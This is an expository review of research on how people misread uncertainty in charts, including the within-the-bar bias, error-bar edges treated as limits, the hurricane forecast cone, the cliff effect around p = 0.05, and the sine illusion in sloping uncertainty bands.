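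In a 2024 conference poster, *Perception of means in bar charts*, Reimann tested more directly whether the within-the-bar bias depends on the bar-tip limit error. In an online experiment, some participants rated how likely a value inside the bar was, and others rated a value outside it. People rated the inside value as more likely, even after Reimann excluded everyone who had made that error. Explaining to some participants that data points can appear on both sides of the tip reduced the bias only slightly. Reimann concludes that the bias can occur without the error.

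The poster's abstract includes neither the number of participants nor the size of the remaining bias. The size matters because no test for the error is perfect. Suppose 20 people in 100 misread the bar, and the test catches 16 of them, who are excluded. Of the 84 people left, 4 still misread it, so the misreaders' share drops from 20% to about 5%, and the average bias would shrink to about a quarter of its original size. If the bias in Reimann's data shrank by that much, undetected misreaders could account for what remained, but if it hardly changed, most of it must have come from people who didn't take the tip as a limit.

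The weak effect of the explanation is also ambiguous. It may mean that misunderstanding the bar causes little of the bias, or that people who misunderstand bars are hard to correct. Wang and colleagues told students in the instructions that the top of the bar was the average, but about a third still marked somewhere else. Cui and colleagues' reminders didn't help either. A failed explanation is therefore only weak evidence against the minority account.

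If most people lean slightly towards the inside, it is puzzling that 73% of Newman and Scholl's participants rated the two values equally. Perhaps they noticed that the values were equally far from the mean and corrected themselves. Reimann's participants, like those in Newman and Scholl's first experiment, rated only one value each, so they had no second value to compare it with. A rating scale can also hide a small lean, since a person whose impressions were 5.2 and 4.9 would answer 5 both times. But neither point explains why the drawings form two clusters, or why most of Cui and colleagues' students put slightly more dots outside the bar than inside.

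The minority account has to explain any substantial bias that remains once the misreaders are excluded. It also has to explain why knowledge of charts and statistics does so little to reduce the bias. If the bias came from simple ignorance of charts, people with high graph literacy should show less of it, but Okan and colleagues found that they showed slightly more. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, students who made the error had taken about as many statistics courses as those who didn't (1.9 and 2.0 on average).

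It seems most likely that misreaders produce much of the average bias and that some other people have a weaker bias. Researchers could test this by asking people to draw the data behind a bar, then rate an inside value and an outside value in sessions far enough apart that they don't remember the first rating. They could then check whether the people who drew balanced data still favoured the inside value.

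### Misremembering where the bar ends

So far we have assumed that readers know where the tip is. People also misperceive or misremember its position, and these errors can go in either direction.

In *Truth or Square*, Ceja, McColeman and colleagues (2020) showed 25 students single bars for half a second, followed by visual noise, and then had them drag the top of a new bar to the height they remembered. On average, the students set tall bars (414 pixels high and 36 wide) 13.9 pixels too low and wide bars (36 high and 414 wide) 4.8 pixels too high. They made no reliable error for squares. Ceja and colleagues think people remember a bar as closer to a square than it was. The pattern was the same in a second experiment where all the bars were equally wide, so the tall ones also had the largest area.

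In a third experiment, 21 students reproduced bars either from memory or by tracing, which meant lining up a bar with a copy that stayed on the screen. They placed the top of tall bars 9.5 pixels too low from memory but 2.5 pixels too high when tracing, so the underestimation of tall bars seems to arise in memory. The cause of the error for wide bars is less clear, because students placed the tops too high in both conditions. They also overshot when tracing squares, so part of the error may come from how people move the mouse.

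The error that Ceja and colleagues found could shift a reader's judgement slightly towards the inside of a tall bar. It was 13.9 pixels, or 3.3% of the bar's height. Someone who misremembered the pupils' mean by the same proportion would place it at 48.3 and, if the scores are normally distributed, should think 45 about 1.2 times as likely as 55. The lowest estimate of that ratio from Newman and Scholl's ratings was 1.7.

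Memory can have the opposite effect for a whole set of bars. In *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs*, 12 students saw a row of adjacent bars for half a second and then marked its average height. Their marks were about 4 pixels too high, or 3% of the height of the frame. If a reader of the pupils' chart made the same error on an axis from 0 to 100, they would place the mean at 53 instead of 50, and 55 should then seem about 1.35 times as likely as 45, which is the reverse of the within-the-bar bias.

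Hanging bars, which reverse the within-the-bar bias, didn't reverse this error. The students' estimates of the average were still too high on the screen, so the hanging bars seemed shorter than they were. Ceja and colleagues attribute the upward error to the shape of the display, in which adjacent bars formed a block 16 times as wide as it was high. When the researchers added a second set of bars or a line to the chart, estimates of the average also moved towards it, by up to 3 pixels.

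These errors all concern the position of a tip or an average, which readers can check while looking at the chart. According to Ceja and colleagues, the errors are most likely to cause trouble when people compare bars on separate graphs and have to remember a height.

### Reducing errors in estimated averages

Kang and colleagues tried to reduce position errors with bars that stayed on the screen. In their first experiment, 52 students clicked on the average height of eight values, shown as bars to half of the students and as points to the other half. Estimates were about 10 pixels closer to the horizontal axis with medium-height bars than with points, and about 13 pixels closer with tall bars. Short bars made no reliable difference. The vertical axis was about 700 pixels long, so even the larger difference was less than 2% of its length.

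The direction of the bias fits Ceja and colleagues' finding, because the medium and tall bars were several times as high as they were wide. Memory may also play a part, even though the bars were visible, because a person looking from one bar to the next has to remember the earlier ones. Kang and colleagues argue that people then take in the whole bar, including its length and area, although the task requires only the edge.

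They then tested three changes to the graph and one to the instructions. The first change added a confidence interval around each tip, which might have drawn attention to the edge. The second completed a rectangular frame around the chart. The third stacked a second bar in a different shade on top of each original bar, which participants had to ignore. To test the instructions, the researchers first gave people practice with a dot at the end of every bar. They then removed the dots and told some participants to imagine the dots were still there. The table gives the average error in pixels, and positive numbers mean that estimates were too close to the axis.

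| Condition | Short bars | Medium bars | Tall bars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bars | −1.6 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 10.0 |
| Confidence intervals | 0.7 | 14.6 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Frame around the chart | 2.6 | 19.1 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Second bar on top | −10.0 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| Practice with dots only | 2.8 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 11.8 |
| Practice, then imagined dots | −3.7 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 4.2 |

Confidence intervals and the frame had no reliable effect. With stacked bars, the average bias was only 1.4 pixels, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Where the original bars were short, the added bars were tall and shifted estimates 10 pixels away from the axis. Where the original bars were tall, the added bars were short and estimates were still too close to the axis. Readers seem to have been influenced by whichever bar was larger.

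Imagining the dots worked better, cutting the average error by more than half compared with plain bars. Practice without the later instruction did not reduce it. The plain-bar group came from the first experiment, so that comparison is weaker than one between groups recruited together, but the comparison with practice alone doesn't have this problem. People can apparently attend to the edge of a bar when they try, which suggests that the bar's shape influences their answer but doesn't determine it.

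The same instruction may not help people who make the bar-tip limit error, because they may know exactly where the edge is and still believe that all the data lie below it. Kang and colleagues suggest that someone judging a single bar may benefit more from direct information about the distribution.

### Replacing the bar

Correll and Gleicher tested three charts that were symmetric about the mean. The violin plot was a coloured shape, widest at the mean, that narrowed above and below it in proportion to probability. The gradient plot was a solid block across the 95% confidence interval, with edges that faded out on both sides. The box plot had a box for the 50% confidence interval and lines that extended to the 95% limits. A fourth group saw ordinary bars with error bars.

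In the experiment, 96 people recruited online each judged 36 graphs of one type. Each graph showed an estimate, such as a candidate's share of the vote in a poll, and a red dot marking a possible result 5, 10 or 15 points above or below it. People rated how likely that result was on a scale from 1 to 7. With bars, they rated dots below the estimate as more likely than dots equally far above it. Correll and Gleicher found no reliable difference with the other three chart types, although with only 24 people per type they could have missed a small one.

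The bars seem to have affected predictions too. Participants predicted whether the candidate would do better or worse than the red dot. The better prediction is that the candidate will beat a dot below the poll's estimate and fall short of one above it. People made the better prediction in 83.2% of trials with bars, compared with 87.4% for box plots, 88.5% for gradient plots and 89.2% for violin plots.

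We can't tell from these results whether most people lean towards the inside of the bar or a few misread the chart, because both accounts predict that a violin plot will reduce the bias. A violin plot has no bar to attract attention to one side of the mean and no tip that could look like the limit of the data. The results are some evidence against the idea that people correct themselves when they have seen values on both sides, since everyone in this experiment saw dots above and below the mean and the bias still appeared. However, the dots came one at a time on different graphs, which made it harder to notice that two of them were equally far from the mean.

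In a follow-up, 48 people read the possible result in a line of text instead of seeing it as a red dot on the graph. When the graph had bars with visible error bars, they still rated values inside the bar about 0.8 points higher than values outside it, so the bias doesn't require a dot on a coloured background. This fits the explanation that people believe bars contain data, but they may also have looked for the number on the axis, which would have drawn their attention into the bar.

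When Correll and Gleicher moved the margin of error into the text as well, leaving a plain bar, the bias went away. This is surprising on either account, because the bar was still there and Newman and Scholl had found the bias with plain bars. The most likely explanation is that people were confused. They made the better prediction in only 62.2% of trials, compared with 91.6% with visible error bars and about 50% expected from guessing. Answers that are partly guesses will show less of any bias. Yet average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, so removing the error bars would be a poor way to reduce the bias.

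Another option is to show the individual values. Students in Wang and colleagues' study estimated averages more accurately from plots of 50 or 150 raw data points than from bars, even though the bars marked the average and the points didn't. When the data were skewed, their estimates from the points shifted from the mean towards the median, but the errors were still smaller than with bars. This supports the view that misreading causes much of the bias, because the points make it obvious that values lie on both sides of the average.

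Better Posters, a newsletter about conference posters, recommends adding the data to the bar as pale, half-transparent points. Wang and colleagues tried a combination of this kind. It produced smaller errors than bars alone but larger errors than normally distributed points without bars, perhaps because the bar gave students a second, misleading place to look for the average.

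## Treating the edge of an error bar or band as a limit

Replacing a bar with a dot and an error bar removes the bar's tip, but the error bar has two ends, and an uncertainty band has an upper and a lower edge. Some readers take these edges as limits, much as people who make the bar-tip limit error take the top of a bar as the highest value in the data. Both mistakes are cases of the extent heuristic, in which a reader takes the furthest visible edge of a mark as the limit of plausible outcomes. Probability falls gradually with distance from the forecast, but a reader who uses this heuristic treats values inside the edge as possible and values outside it as impossible.

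In the forecast for the twenty-sixth pupil, probability changes little at the edges of the 95% prediction interval. The interval ran from 30 to 70, and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10.2.

| Score | Position | Chance of exactly this score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Centre of the interval | 3.9% |
| 67 | Inside | 0.98% |
| 69 | Just inside | 0.69% |
| 71 | Just outside | 0.47% |
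| 73 | Outside | 0.31% |

The chance falls by 29% between 67 and 69, by 32% between 69 and 71, and by 34% between 71 and 73, so the drop across the edge is similar to the drops on either side. Scores of 50 and 69 are both inside the interval, but 50 is almost six times as likely. The curve is steepest near 40 and 60, where the chart has no edge. An 80% interval for the same pupil would end at 37 and 63, which would put a score of 65 outside it without making that score any less likely.

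Suppose a reader thinks that every score between 30 and 70 is equally likely and that no other score can occur.

| Range of scores | Normal forecast | Flat, with hard limits |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 38% | 25% |
| 60 to 70 | 14% | 25% |
| Above 65 | 7% | 12.5% |
| Above 70 | 2.5% | 0% |

This reader underestimates the probability of values in the middle of the interval and overestimates the probability of values near its edges. Treating values above 70 as impossible is an error of only 2.5 percentage points, but it can be the most expensive one. A precaution against an event with a 2.5% chance is worth taking if the event would cost more than 40 times as much as the precaution, but someone who thinks the event is impossible has no reason to take it.

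### How this differs from the within-the-bar bias

Some recent writing calls this misreading the within-the-bar bias, which is a different one. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026) describe that bias as mistaking error bars for regions of uniform probability. Newman and Scholl measured a difference in how readers judged the two sides of a mean, which they traced to the graph's bar beneath it.

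The two errors lead to different answers. If a bar rises to 50 and its error bar runs from 30 to 70, a reader with the within-the-bar bias thinks 45 is more likely than 55, but has no reason to misjudge 69 and 71, because both are above the bar. A reader who takes the ends of the error bar as limits makes no mistake about 45 and 55, because both are within the limits, but thinks that 69 is possible and 71 isn't.

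The two biases also need different remedies. Removing the bar eliminates the within-the-bar bias, as Pentoney and Berger found, but leaves the ends of the interval as sharp as before. Fading the ends would still leave the bar in place. Anyone who treats Newman and Scholl's ratings as evidence about error bars in general will therefore misjudge the problem and may choose the wrong design.

### What people picture inside the band

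The evidence on whether people picture a flat or a peaked distribution inside an interval is mixed. Joslyn and Savelli, in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, review an experiment by Tak and colleagues, who showed people several displays of an interval and asked for the probability of exceeding various values. With every display, most people's answers implied a roughly normal distribution, but the answers of people with low numeracy implied a flatter one. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) gave people prediction intervals for the annual rainfall of fictitious towns. Joslyn and Savelli cite this study as evidence that people in general assume a relatively flat distribution. People also tend to think a tornado is about equally likely everywhere inside the outline of a warning area, although the risk is usually lower near the south-western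 edge.

A reader's best guess is weak evidence of the shape of the distribution they imagine. In *Where Are You?*, Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues showed 85 students a map with a blue region that represented a phone's estimate of their location. Some saw a circle whose sharp border marked a 95% confidence interval, and others saw a patch that faded towards its edge. When the map showed a single region and the students had to click on their most probable location, they chose the centre with both designs. They may have pictured a peak there, but the centre is also the sensible guess for someone who thinks every point in the circle is equally likely, because it minimises the average distance from the true location.

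The same students also saw two regions of different sizes, which represented conflicting readings from two phones in the same place. Half chose a point between the two but closer to the smaller, more certain one. This strategy was about as common with circles as with faded patches, so a sharp border didn't stop students from treating uncertainty as a matter of degree.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions*, Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to estimate the probability that a predicted value in a forecast over time would fall within a given range. Each person used five designs: a plain band, overlapping bands for several levels of probability, a band that faded, circles that shrank away from the centre, and coloured markers. People did worst with the coloured markers. They did about as well with the plain band as with the other three designs,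 which show directly that probability decreases with distance from the centre. Those three should have had an advantage if many people had pictured a flat distribution inside the plain band.

This is only indirect evidence about shape, because Karagappa and colleagues added up the sizes of the errors and ignored their direction. A more direct test would be to ask readers how likely the value is to fall in each of two equally wide ranges, one in the middle of the band and one just inside its edge. Readers who pictured the probability as flat across the band would give the same answer for both.

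A second study had 31 participants from health authorities, medicine and neuroscience. In about a third of the tasks, they said they lacked information they needed. Some wanted to know about the forecasting model, and others how the interval related to likelihood. Those who asked about likelihood may have had no definite distribution in mind, so a researcher who forces them to give a number could mistake a guess for a belief.

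### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map for each storm with a cone that widens along the forecast track. According to the agency's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*, forecasters have built the standard cone the same way since 2007. They draw a circle around each forecast position of the storm's centre, with a radius larger than 67% of their track errors over the previous five years, and then join the circles.

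The storm's centre should therefore be outside the circle at a given forecast time about one time in three. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ in every direction, a circle of radius r contains the centre with probability 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²). The density at the circle's edge, as a fraction of the density in the middle, is exp(−r²/2σ²), or 1 minus that probability. A place on the edge of a 67% circle is therefore 33% as likely to be the storm's position as the forecast point, compared with 15% at the edge of the pupil's 95% interval. This makes the cone's edge a particularly poor limit, and it concerns only the storm's centre, while the winds and rain can reach much further.

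Many people still treat the edge of the cone as a limit. Hegarty and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people assumed there was little or no chance of the hurricane leaving the cone. Padilla and colleagues, in their chapter on uncertainty visualization, call this pattern "visual boundaries = cognitive categories". People see the area inside a contour as the danger zone and places just outside it as safe. Even specialists can describe the edge imprecisely. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* gives locations inside the cone a 66% likelihood of being struck by the storm's centre, but 66% is the probability that the centre will be somewhere in the circle, so the probability for any one town is lower.

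Other readers take the cone's width as the size of the storm, and since the cone widens with time, they conclude that the storm will grow. Joslyn and Savelli report that people expect a larger and more damaging hurricane when they see the cone than when they see a set of possible paths, and that researchers have found the same misreading among emergency managers. People who take the cone as a danger zone and people who take it as the storm's extent will both call a town outside it safe, so researchers have to ask about size or damage to tell the two groups apart. In one experiment, people were less inclined to mistake the cone's width for the storm's size after reading that the width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm".

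In 2026 the Center began to issue an experimental cone alongside the standard one. It uses ellipses based on the 90th percentile of two kinds of error, along the track (the storm arrives early or late) and across it (National Weather Service, 2026). The new edge shouldn't be read as a 90% boundary, either. If each half-axis equals the 90th percentile of error in its direction, and the two kinds of error are independent and normal, the ellipse contains the storm's centre only about 74% of the time, so its edge is still far from a limit.

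Better maps may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Le nuove mappe degli uragani sono più chiare*, Caridi (2026) reports on a Florida State University study in which more precise and complete hurricane graphics helped people locate the threat but didn't lead them to take adequate safety measures.

### Reading a range as a high and a low

Taking the width of the cone as the size of the storm is an example of the deterministic construal error, in which people read an uncertainty interval as a fixed quantity. Savelli and Joslyn came across this error in the experiments on temperature forecasts that they published in 2013 as *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*. (Padilla and colleagues' chapter attributes the finding to Joslyn and LeClerc and describes 95% confidence intervals, but Joslyn and Savelli's own account describes 80% predictive intervals.)

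The forecasts gave a best estimate for the daytime high and another for the night-time low, each in the middle of a bracket that marked an 80% interval. A prominent key explained every number. When the researchers asked for the most likely daytime high, some people gave the top of the bracket, and when they asked for the most likely night-time low, some gave the bottom. Overall, 36% of participants mistook the bracket for the range of temperatures over the day.

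Treating the edge as a limit differs from the deterministic construal error, in which a reader takes the edge as the forecast itself. Suppose the best forecast for the daytime high is 41°F and the interval runs from 38 to 44. A reader who treats the edges as limits still expects about 41, but one who makes the deterministic construal error expects 44, which the day has only a 10% chance of reaching. If the forecast low is 35°F with an interval from 32 to 38, the second reader will expect a freeze and may issue a warning that a 10% chance of 32 or below doesn't justify.

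Savelli and Joslyn first suspected their design, so they tried several others. They drew the bracket with broken lines, replaced it with a bar that had blurred ends, turned it around, and moved the key inside the forecast. They also joined the actual high and low with a line to show the daily range. None of these changes affected the error rate much. Then they replaced the picture with words: "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F". This is the corrected wording from *Corrigendum* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2022), which fixed an error in the published figure. With the text version, 94% of people identified the high and the low correctly.

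Padilla and colleagues argue that the error may be a bias of the visual system, since it occurred with pictures and not with text. One of the failed designs counts against this, because it showed only the best forecast, a plus-or-minus sign and a number. Readers had to add the two numbers to find the upper temperature, and some did so and still gave the wrong answer. People also misread rain forecasts that have no picture. In a German survey, most respondents thought a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

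Joslyn and Savelli offer a more general explanation, which is that people find a single outcome easier to think about than a range of outcomes with probabilities, so they settle on the easier meaning before they notice the other. They are more likely to do this when they have often seen a fixed quantity that fits, such as the daily high and low that weather websites often show. This would explain why the key did so little, because people who think they already understand a chart have no reason to read its key. It also fits the finding that people made fewer errors after their first trial but weren't helped by having an experimenter read the key aloud at the start.

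How much damage the error does is less clear. Joslyn and Savelli report that it harmed the decisions of people who made it, but they found no overall difference in decision quality between the bracket and the text. With intervals in either form, people recognised unreliable forecasts better than they did with a single number. The 36% rate may be a poor guide to other charts, since few intervals are as easy to mistake for something else as a temperature range is for a daily high and low. Most experiments can't measure the rate because researchers tell participants in advance that the chart shows uncertainty.

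### Trust in a band and its label

Readers need the percentage on an edge's label to know what the edge means. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) tested how much attention people pay to this percentage, as part of three studies of COVID-19 forecasts with 1,299 participants in total.

In the first study, 200 US residents rated the trustworthiness of 16 charts of forecast deaths on a scale from 0 to 100. One chart showed a 95% band, one showed a single line for the median forecast, and the others showed between two and 15 forecasts from different research groups. People trusted the band most, rating it about 10 points above the single line and between 18 and 36 points above the charts with several forecasts. Trust in those charts rose with the number of forecasts up to about nine and then levelled off.

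The participants also predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. Deaths fell by 32%, and people were less likely to predict a fall from the band than from most of the charts with several forecasts. This could be because the forecasts in those charts covered a different range from the band. In the second study (299 people), the researchers therefore chose forecasts that roughly matched the band's range, and people still predicted less accurately from the band than from those charts. However, the researchers judged the predictions in both studies by what happened over a single fortnight, and a reasonable reading of an uncertain forecast can turn out wrong.

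In the second study, 5 of the 99 people who saw the band alone were unsure about the trend, compared with 24 of the 100 who also saw a best-case forecast and 20 of the 100 who also saw a worst-case forecast. A forecast well away from the rest would puzzle anyone who took the band's edge as a limit. It might also puzzle people who understood the band but didn't know which forecast to believe.

In the third study, Padilla and colleagues tested the effect of the label by showing 800 people the same band and telling different groups that it was a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% confidence interval.

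| Label | Average trust (0 to 100) | Spread implied by the label, relative to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66.5 | 0.8 times |
| 95% | 70.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 52.9 | 2.9 times |
| 25% | 50.7 | 6.2 times |

The last column assumes a normal distribution. A 95% interval extends 1.96 SDs to each side of the centre and a 25% interval only 0.32, so if both have the same edges, the SD for the 25% interval is about six times as large. Trust was about 17 points lower at 50% than at 95%, so people did respond to the label. But they trusted the 25% band about as much as the 50% band, although its forecast was twice as uncertain. The difference between 95% and 99% was also too small to be reliable. People seem to have sorted the labels into high and low numbers without working out what each implied about the forecast.

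Padilla and colleagues conclude that people don't scale their trust appropriately, but that conclusion depends on what trust should mean. They consider a rating of 50 reasonable for a 50% interval, which treats trust as the probability that the interval contains the outcome. But a forecaster whose 25% intervals contain the outcome 25% of the time is as well calibrated as one whose 95% intervals contain it 95% of the time, and a participant could reasonably trust both equally. Each participant also saw only one label, with no other to compare it to. A question about the chance of an outcome outside the band would have had a correct answer, from 1% for the 99% band to 75% for the 25% band.

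### When an interval just touches zero

Scientists have a reason to care about the edge of a 95% confidence interval, because they conventionally call a drug's effect statistically significant if the interval excludes zero. The edge touches zero when the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug has no effect, is 0.05. Many researchers become much less confident in a result as soon as the edge crosses zero, and psychologists call this sudden drop the cliff effect.

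Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, measured the drop in confidence among 113 researchers who used statistics in their work. The researchers saw results from imaginary drug trials, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.8, and moved a slider between 0 and 1 to show how confident they were that the drug increased body weight. Each researcher saw the results in four formats: text with a p-value, an ordinary error bar, a gradient plot, and a violin plot that also had faded ends.

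The cliff is the drop in confidence between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06. In the trials with 50 people, the interval runs from 0.04 to 1.75 when p = 0.04 and from −0.04 to 1.67 when p = 0.06, a shift of only about 5% of its length. Someone with no prior opinion about the drug should be about 98% sure of a positive effect when p = 0.04 and 97% sure when p = 0.06, a drop of 0.01. A reader who suspected that the drug did nothing could justify a larger drop, perhaps as much as 0.1.

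In Helske and colleagues' statistical model, an average participant's confidence dropped by 0.29 at the edge of the ordinary error bar and by 0.15 with the gradient or violin plot, with the text version in between. Softening the edge therefore halved the drop, but it was still larger than the evidence justified, possibly because both softer designs still marked the 95% point, where the fading began.

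The drawn edge alone can't explain the cliff, because the cliff also appeared with text, which has no edge. Training probably contributes, since the participants with expertise in statistics and machine learning had the largest cliffs with every display and are the most used to checking whether an interval includes zero. Many participants came from networks where researchers criticise this habit, so Helske and colleagues expect the cliff to be larger among scientists in general.

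In a second experiment, 37 researchers compared a treatment group with a control group, each with its own interval. The average drop was only 0.07 with ordinary error bars and 0.01 with the gradient plot and the smooth violin plot. It was 0.06 with a violin plot divided into visible steps, possibly because the steps acted as edges. However, a few people with very large drops strongly influenced that average.

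The cliff may have nearly vanished because the sample was small, but the geometry of the chart could also explain it. When two groups are equally large and variable, a p-value of 0.05 for their difference corresponds to intervals that overlap by about 30% of their length. Neither interval's edge lines up with anything at that point, so nothing in the chart could cause a sudden loss of confidence. The edges meet at a p-value of about 0.006. A cliff caused by the drawing should appear there, well outside the range in which Helske and colleagues measured the drop.

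## Why an uncertainty band looks narrower where its curve is steep

A reader who knows exactly what a band's edges mean can still misjudge how far apart they are. Because of the sine illusion, a band of constant vertical width appears at its full width at the peaks and troughs, where the curve is briefly level, and looks narrower on the slopes between them. A forecast therefore seems most certain when the quantity is changing fastest.

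### From Playfair's trade chart to the sine curve

An early example is William Playfair's 1786 chart of England's trade with the East Indies, which shows exports and imports as two curves and labels the shaded gap between them as the balance against England. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, plotted this gap as its own curve, which rises and falls rapidly around 1760. On Playfair's chart, they wrote, the peak "goes almost unnoticed". Exports and imports were both climbing at the time. Vanderplas and Hofmann (2015), in *Signs of the Sine Illusion*, add that the gap around 1763 was about as large as the one in 1710 and about 1.5 times as large as the one around 1770, but looks smaller than either.

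Cleveland and McGill also drew nine pairs of curves that seem to get closer together from left to right. The true vertical differences, which they plotted separately, follow quite different patterns. They explained that "the brain wants to judge minimum distance between the curves" instead of vertical distance. They ran no experiment to test this because they thought a few examples were convincing enough. The examples show that the illusion exists but not how large it is.

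Ross Day and Erica Stecher introduced the usual form of the illusion in 1991. They placed vertical lines of equal length side by side, with their midpoints along an invisible sine curve, and the lines at the peaks and troughs looked longer than the lines on the slopes. According to Vanderplas and Hofmann, any curve whose slope changes will produce the effect, even if it doesn't repeat like a sine wave.

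Accounts of Day and Stecher's explanation differ. *Sine Illusion*, a page on the website Michael's Visual Phenomena & Optical Illusions, quotes their abstract, which describes a "perceptual compromise" between the height of the lines and the larger overall dimensions of the figure at the turns. Day and Stecher considered this the same in principle as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which fins at the ends of a line change its apparent length. Vanderplas and Hofmann also mention the Müller-Lyer illusion, but credit Day and Stecher with the idea that people apply their experience of solid objects to flat drawings. The lines resemble a road over rolling hills, seen from slightly above, and a real road stays the same width as it climbs.

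These ideas may be compatible, since experience with solid objects could be the reason for the compromise. An impression of depth doesn't seem to be enough by itself, though. The website's demonstration can replace the vertical lines with horizontal stripes, and its author then sees a strong three-dimensional shape but no illusion of size. (This is only one person's impression.)

### The geometry of a sloping band

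Over a short stretch, a band is roughly a straight strip. Its edges are parallel lines with slope s, a vertical distance L apart. From a point on the lower edge, draw one segment straight up to the upper edge and another at right angles to the band. The two segments form a right-angled triangle with part of the upper edge, and the vertical segment is the longest side. The angle between the segments is the angle θ at which the band climbs, so the perpendicular width is L cos θ. Because s = tan θ, this is the same as

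perpendicular width = L / √(1 + s²).

A band with a vertical width of 10 has a perpendicular width of 10 where it is level, 7.1 at a slope of 1 and 3.2 at a slope of 3. Falling stretches have the same perpendicular width as equally steep rising ones, because the formula squares the slope. The formula becomes less accurate where a wide band bends sharply. Vanderplas and Hofmann derived a version that allows for the bend, in which the halves of the band above and below the curve have different perpendicular widths.

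The slope in the formula is the slope on the page, so it depends on the chart's proportions as well as the data. For example, a forecast of daily hospital admissions during an epidemic wave might follow a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1,000. The curve rises most steeply 20 days before the peak, when the forecast is 607 admissions and increasing by about 30 a day. The band is a 95% prediction interval that extends 100 admissions above and below the curve on every date. The chart is 12 cm wide and covers 120 days, with a vertical axis from 0 to 1,200.

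If the chart is 6 cm high, one day spans 0.1 cm horizontally and 30 admissions span 0.15 cm vertically, so the steepest slope is about 1.5. The slope is proportional to the chart's height.

| Height of chart | Steepest slope on the page | Vertical width of band | Perpendicular width at steepest point | Perpendicular as share of vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.76 | 0.5 cm | 0.40 cm | 80% |
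| 6 cm | 1.5 | 1 cm | 0.55 cm | 55% |
| 12 cm | 3.0 | 2 cm | 0.63 cm | 31% |

If a designer doubles the chart's height from 6 to 12 cm to show the uncertainty more clearly, the band's visible width doubles at the peak, but its perpendicular width at the steepest point grows by only 0.08 cm. However tall the chart is, the perpendicular width there can't exceed the band's horizontal width, which is the 6.6 days that the wave takes to rise by 200 admissions, or 0.66 cm on the page.

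Forecasters are often uncertain about a wave's timing as well as its height, which makes the illusion more misleading. Suppose they think the whole wave could be 10% higher or lower and arrive three days earlier or later, and that both ranges are 95% intervals for independent errors. At the peak, the height error is ±100 admissions, and the timing error hardly matters because the curve is level. At the steepest point, the height error is ±60.7 admissions and the timing error adds ±3 × 30.3 ≈ ±91, which combine to give ±√(60.7² + 91²) ≈ ±109. The band should be about 219 admissions wide on the rise and 200 at the peak. But on the 6 cm chart, its perpendicular width on the rise corresponds to only about 120 admissions. A reader who judged by perpendicular width would think the forecast was much more certain on the rise than at the peak, when it is slightly less certain.

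Vanderplas and Hofmann found similar effects in real data. The spread of daily US petrol prices doubled between 1995 and 2014, but the ups and downs of the price hide this on an ordinary chart. The spread looks small where prices fell steeply at the end of 2008, although it was larger that October than in the preceding months. They had to remove the overall trend from ozone measurements around Houston before they could see that ozone levels varied more at higher temperatures.

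### How strong the illusion is

If people judged lines entirely by perpendicular width, a designer could cancel the illusion by making each vertical line √(1 + s²) times as long. Vanderplas and Hofmann tested how much of this correction people need. They gave the correction a weight w and set the length of each line to

new length = (1 − w) × original length + w × fully corrected length.

A weight of 0 leaves the lines unchanged, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. They also tested a correction, weighted the same way, that keeps the lines at their true length and stretches the horizontal axis where the curve is steep.

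Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Reddit saw lines along a curve and, without seeing the weight, pressed plus and minus buttons until all the lines seemed equally long. Each person was meant to complete six trials with each correction, one starting from a weight of 0, one from 1 and four from values in between. After exclusions, the analysis covered 125 people and 1,210 trials.

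People's answers depended on where they started. With the vertical correction, they stopped at a weight of about 0.14 when they started from 0, and at about 0.67 when they started from 1. With the horizontal correction, they stopped at about 0.10 and 0.63. Between these limits, the lines apparently looked equal enough that people saw no reason to continue. Both ranges lie above 0, so people do see equal lines as unequal, but they also lie below 1, so the full formula overstates the illusion.

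The true ranges may be wider than this. Vanderplas and Hofmann discarded 592 trials in which the participant hadn't pressed either button. Many of these people were probably clicking through the task, but some may have thought that the lines already looked equal. Including them would have lowered the bottom of each range and raised the top. Answers also varied a great deal from trial to trial. The standard deviation within one person's trials was about 0.30, twice the standard deviation between people. (The paper's text states the reverse, but this is what its estimates show.)

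The weights allow an estimate of how wide a sloping band looks, although no participant estimated width. If lines look equal when their lengths follow the weighted formula, a line of true length L on a slope must look shorter by the same factor, with an apparent length of L / (1 − w + w√(1 + s²)). The table applies this to a band with a vertical width of 10, using a weight of 0.4, near the middle of the vertical range.

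| Slope on the page | Perpendicular width | Inferred apparent width, weight 0.4 | Inferred range, weights 0.67 to 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 to 9.5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 to 7.7 |

At a slope of 3, the band would appear to be about 54% of its vertical width, while its perpendicular width is 32% of the vertical. This fits the idea that the apparent width is a compromise between the two. Michael's Visual Phenomena & Optical Illusions also reports that about half of the available compensation looks right in its own demonstration.

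The estimate may be too generous for a shaded band. Participants in the study saw separate vertical lines, which marked the direction they were supposed to measure. A band has no vertical marks inside it, so readers may rely more heavily on the perpendicular width. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *SineStream*, also note that the illusion is stronger when the two edges are close together, which means a single weight can't be right for every band.

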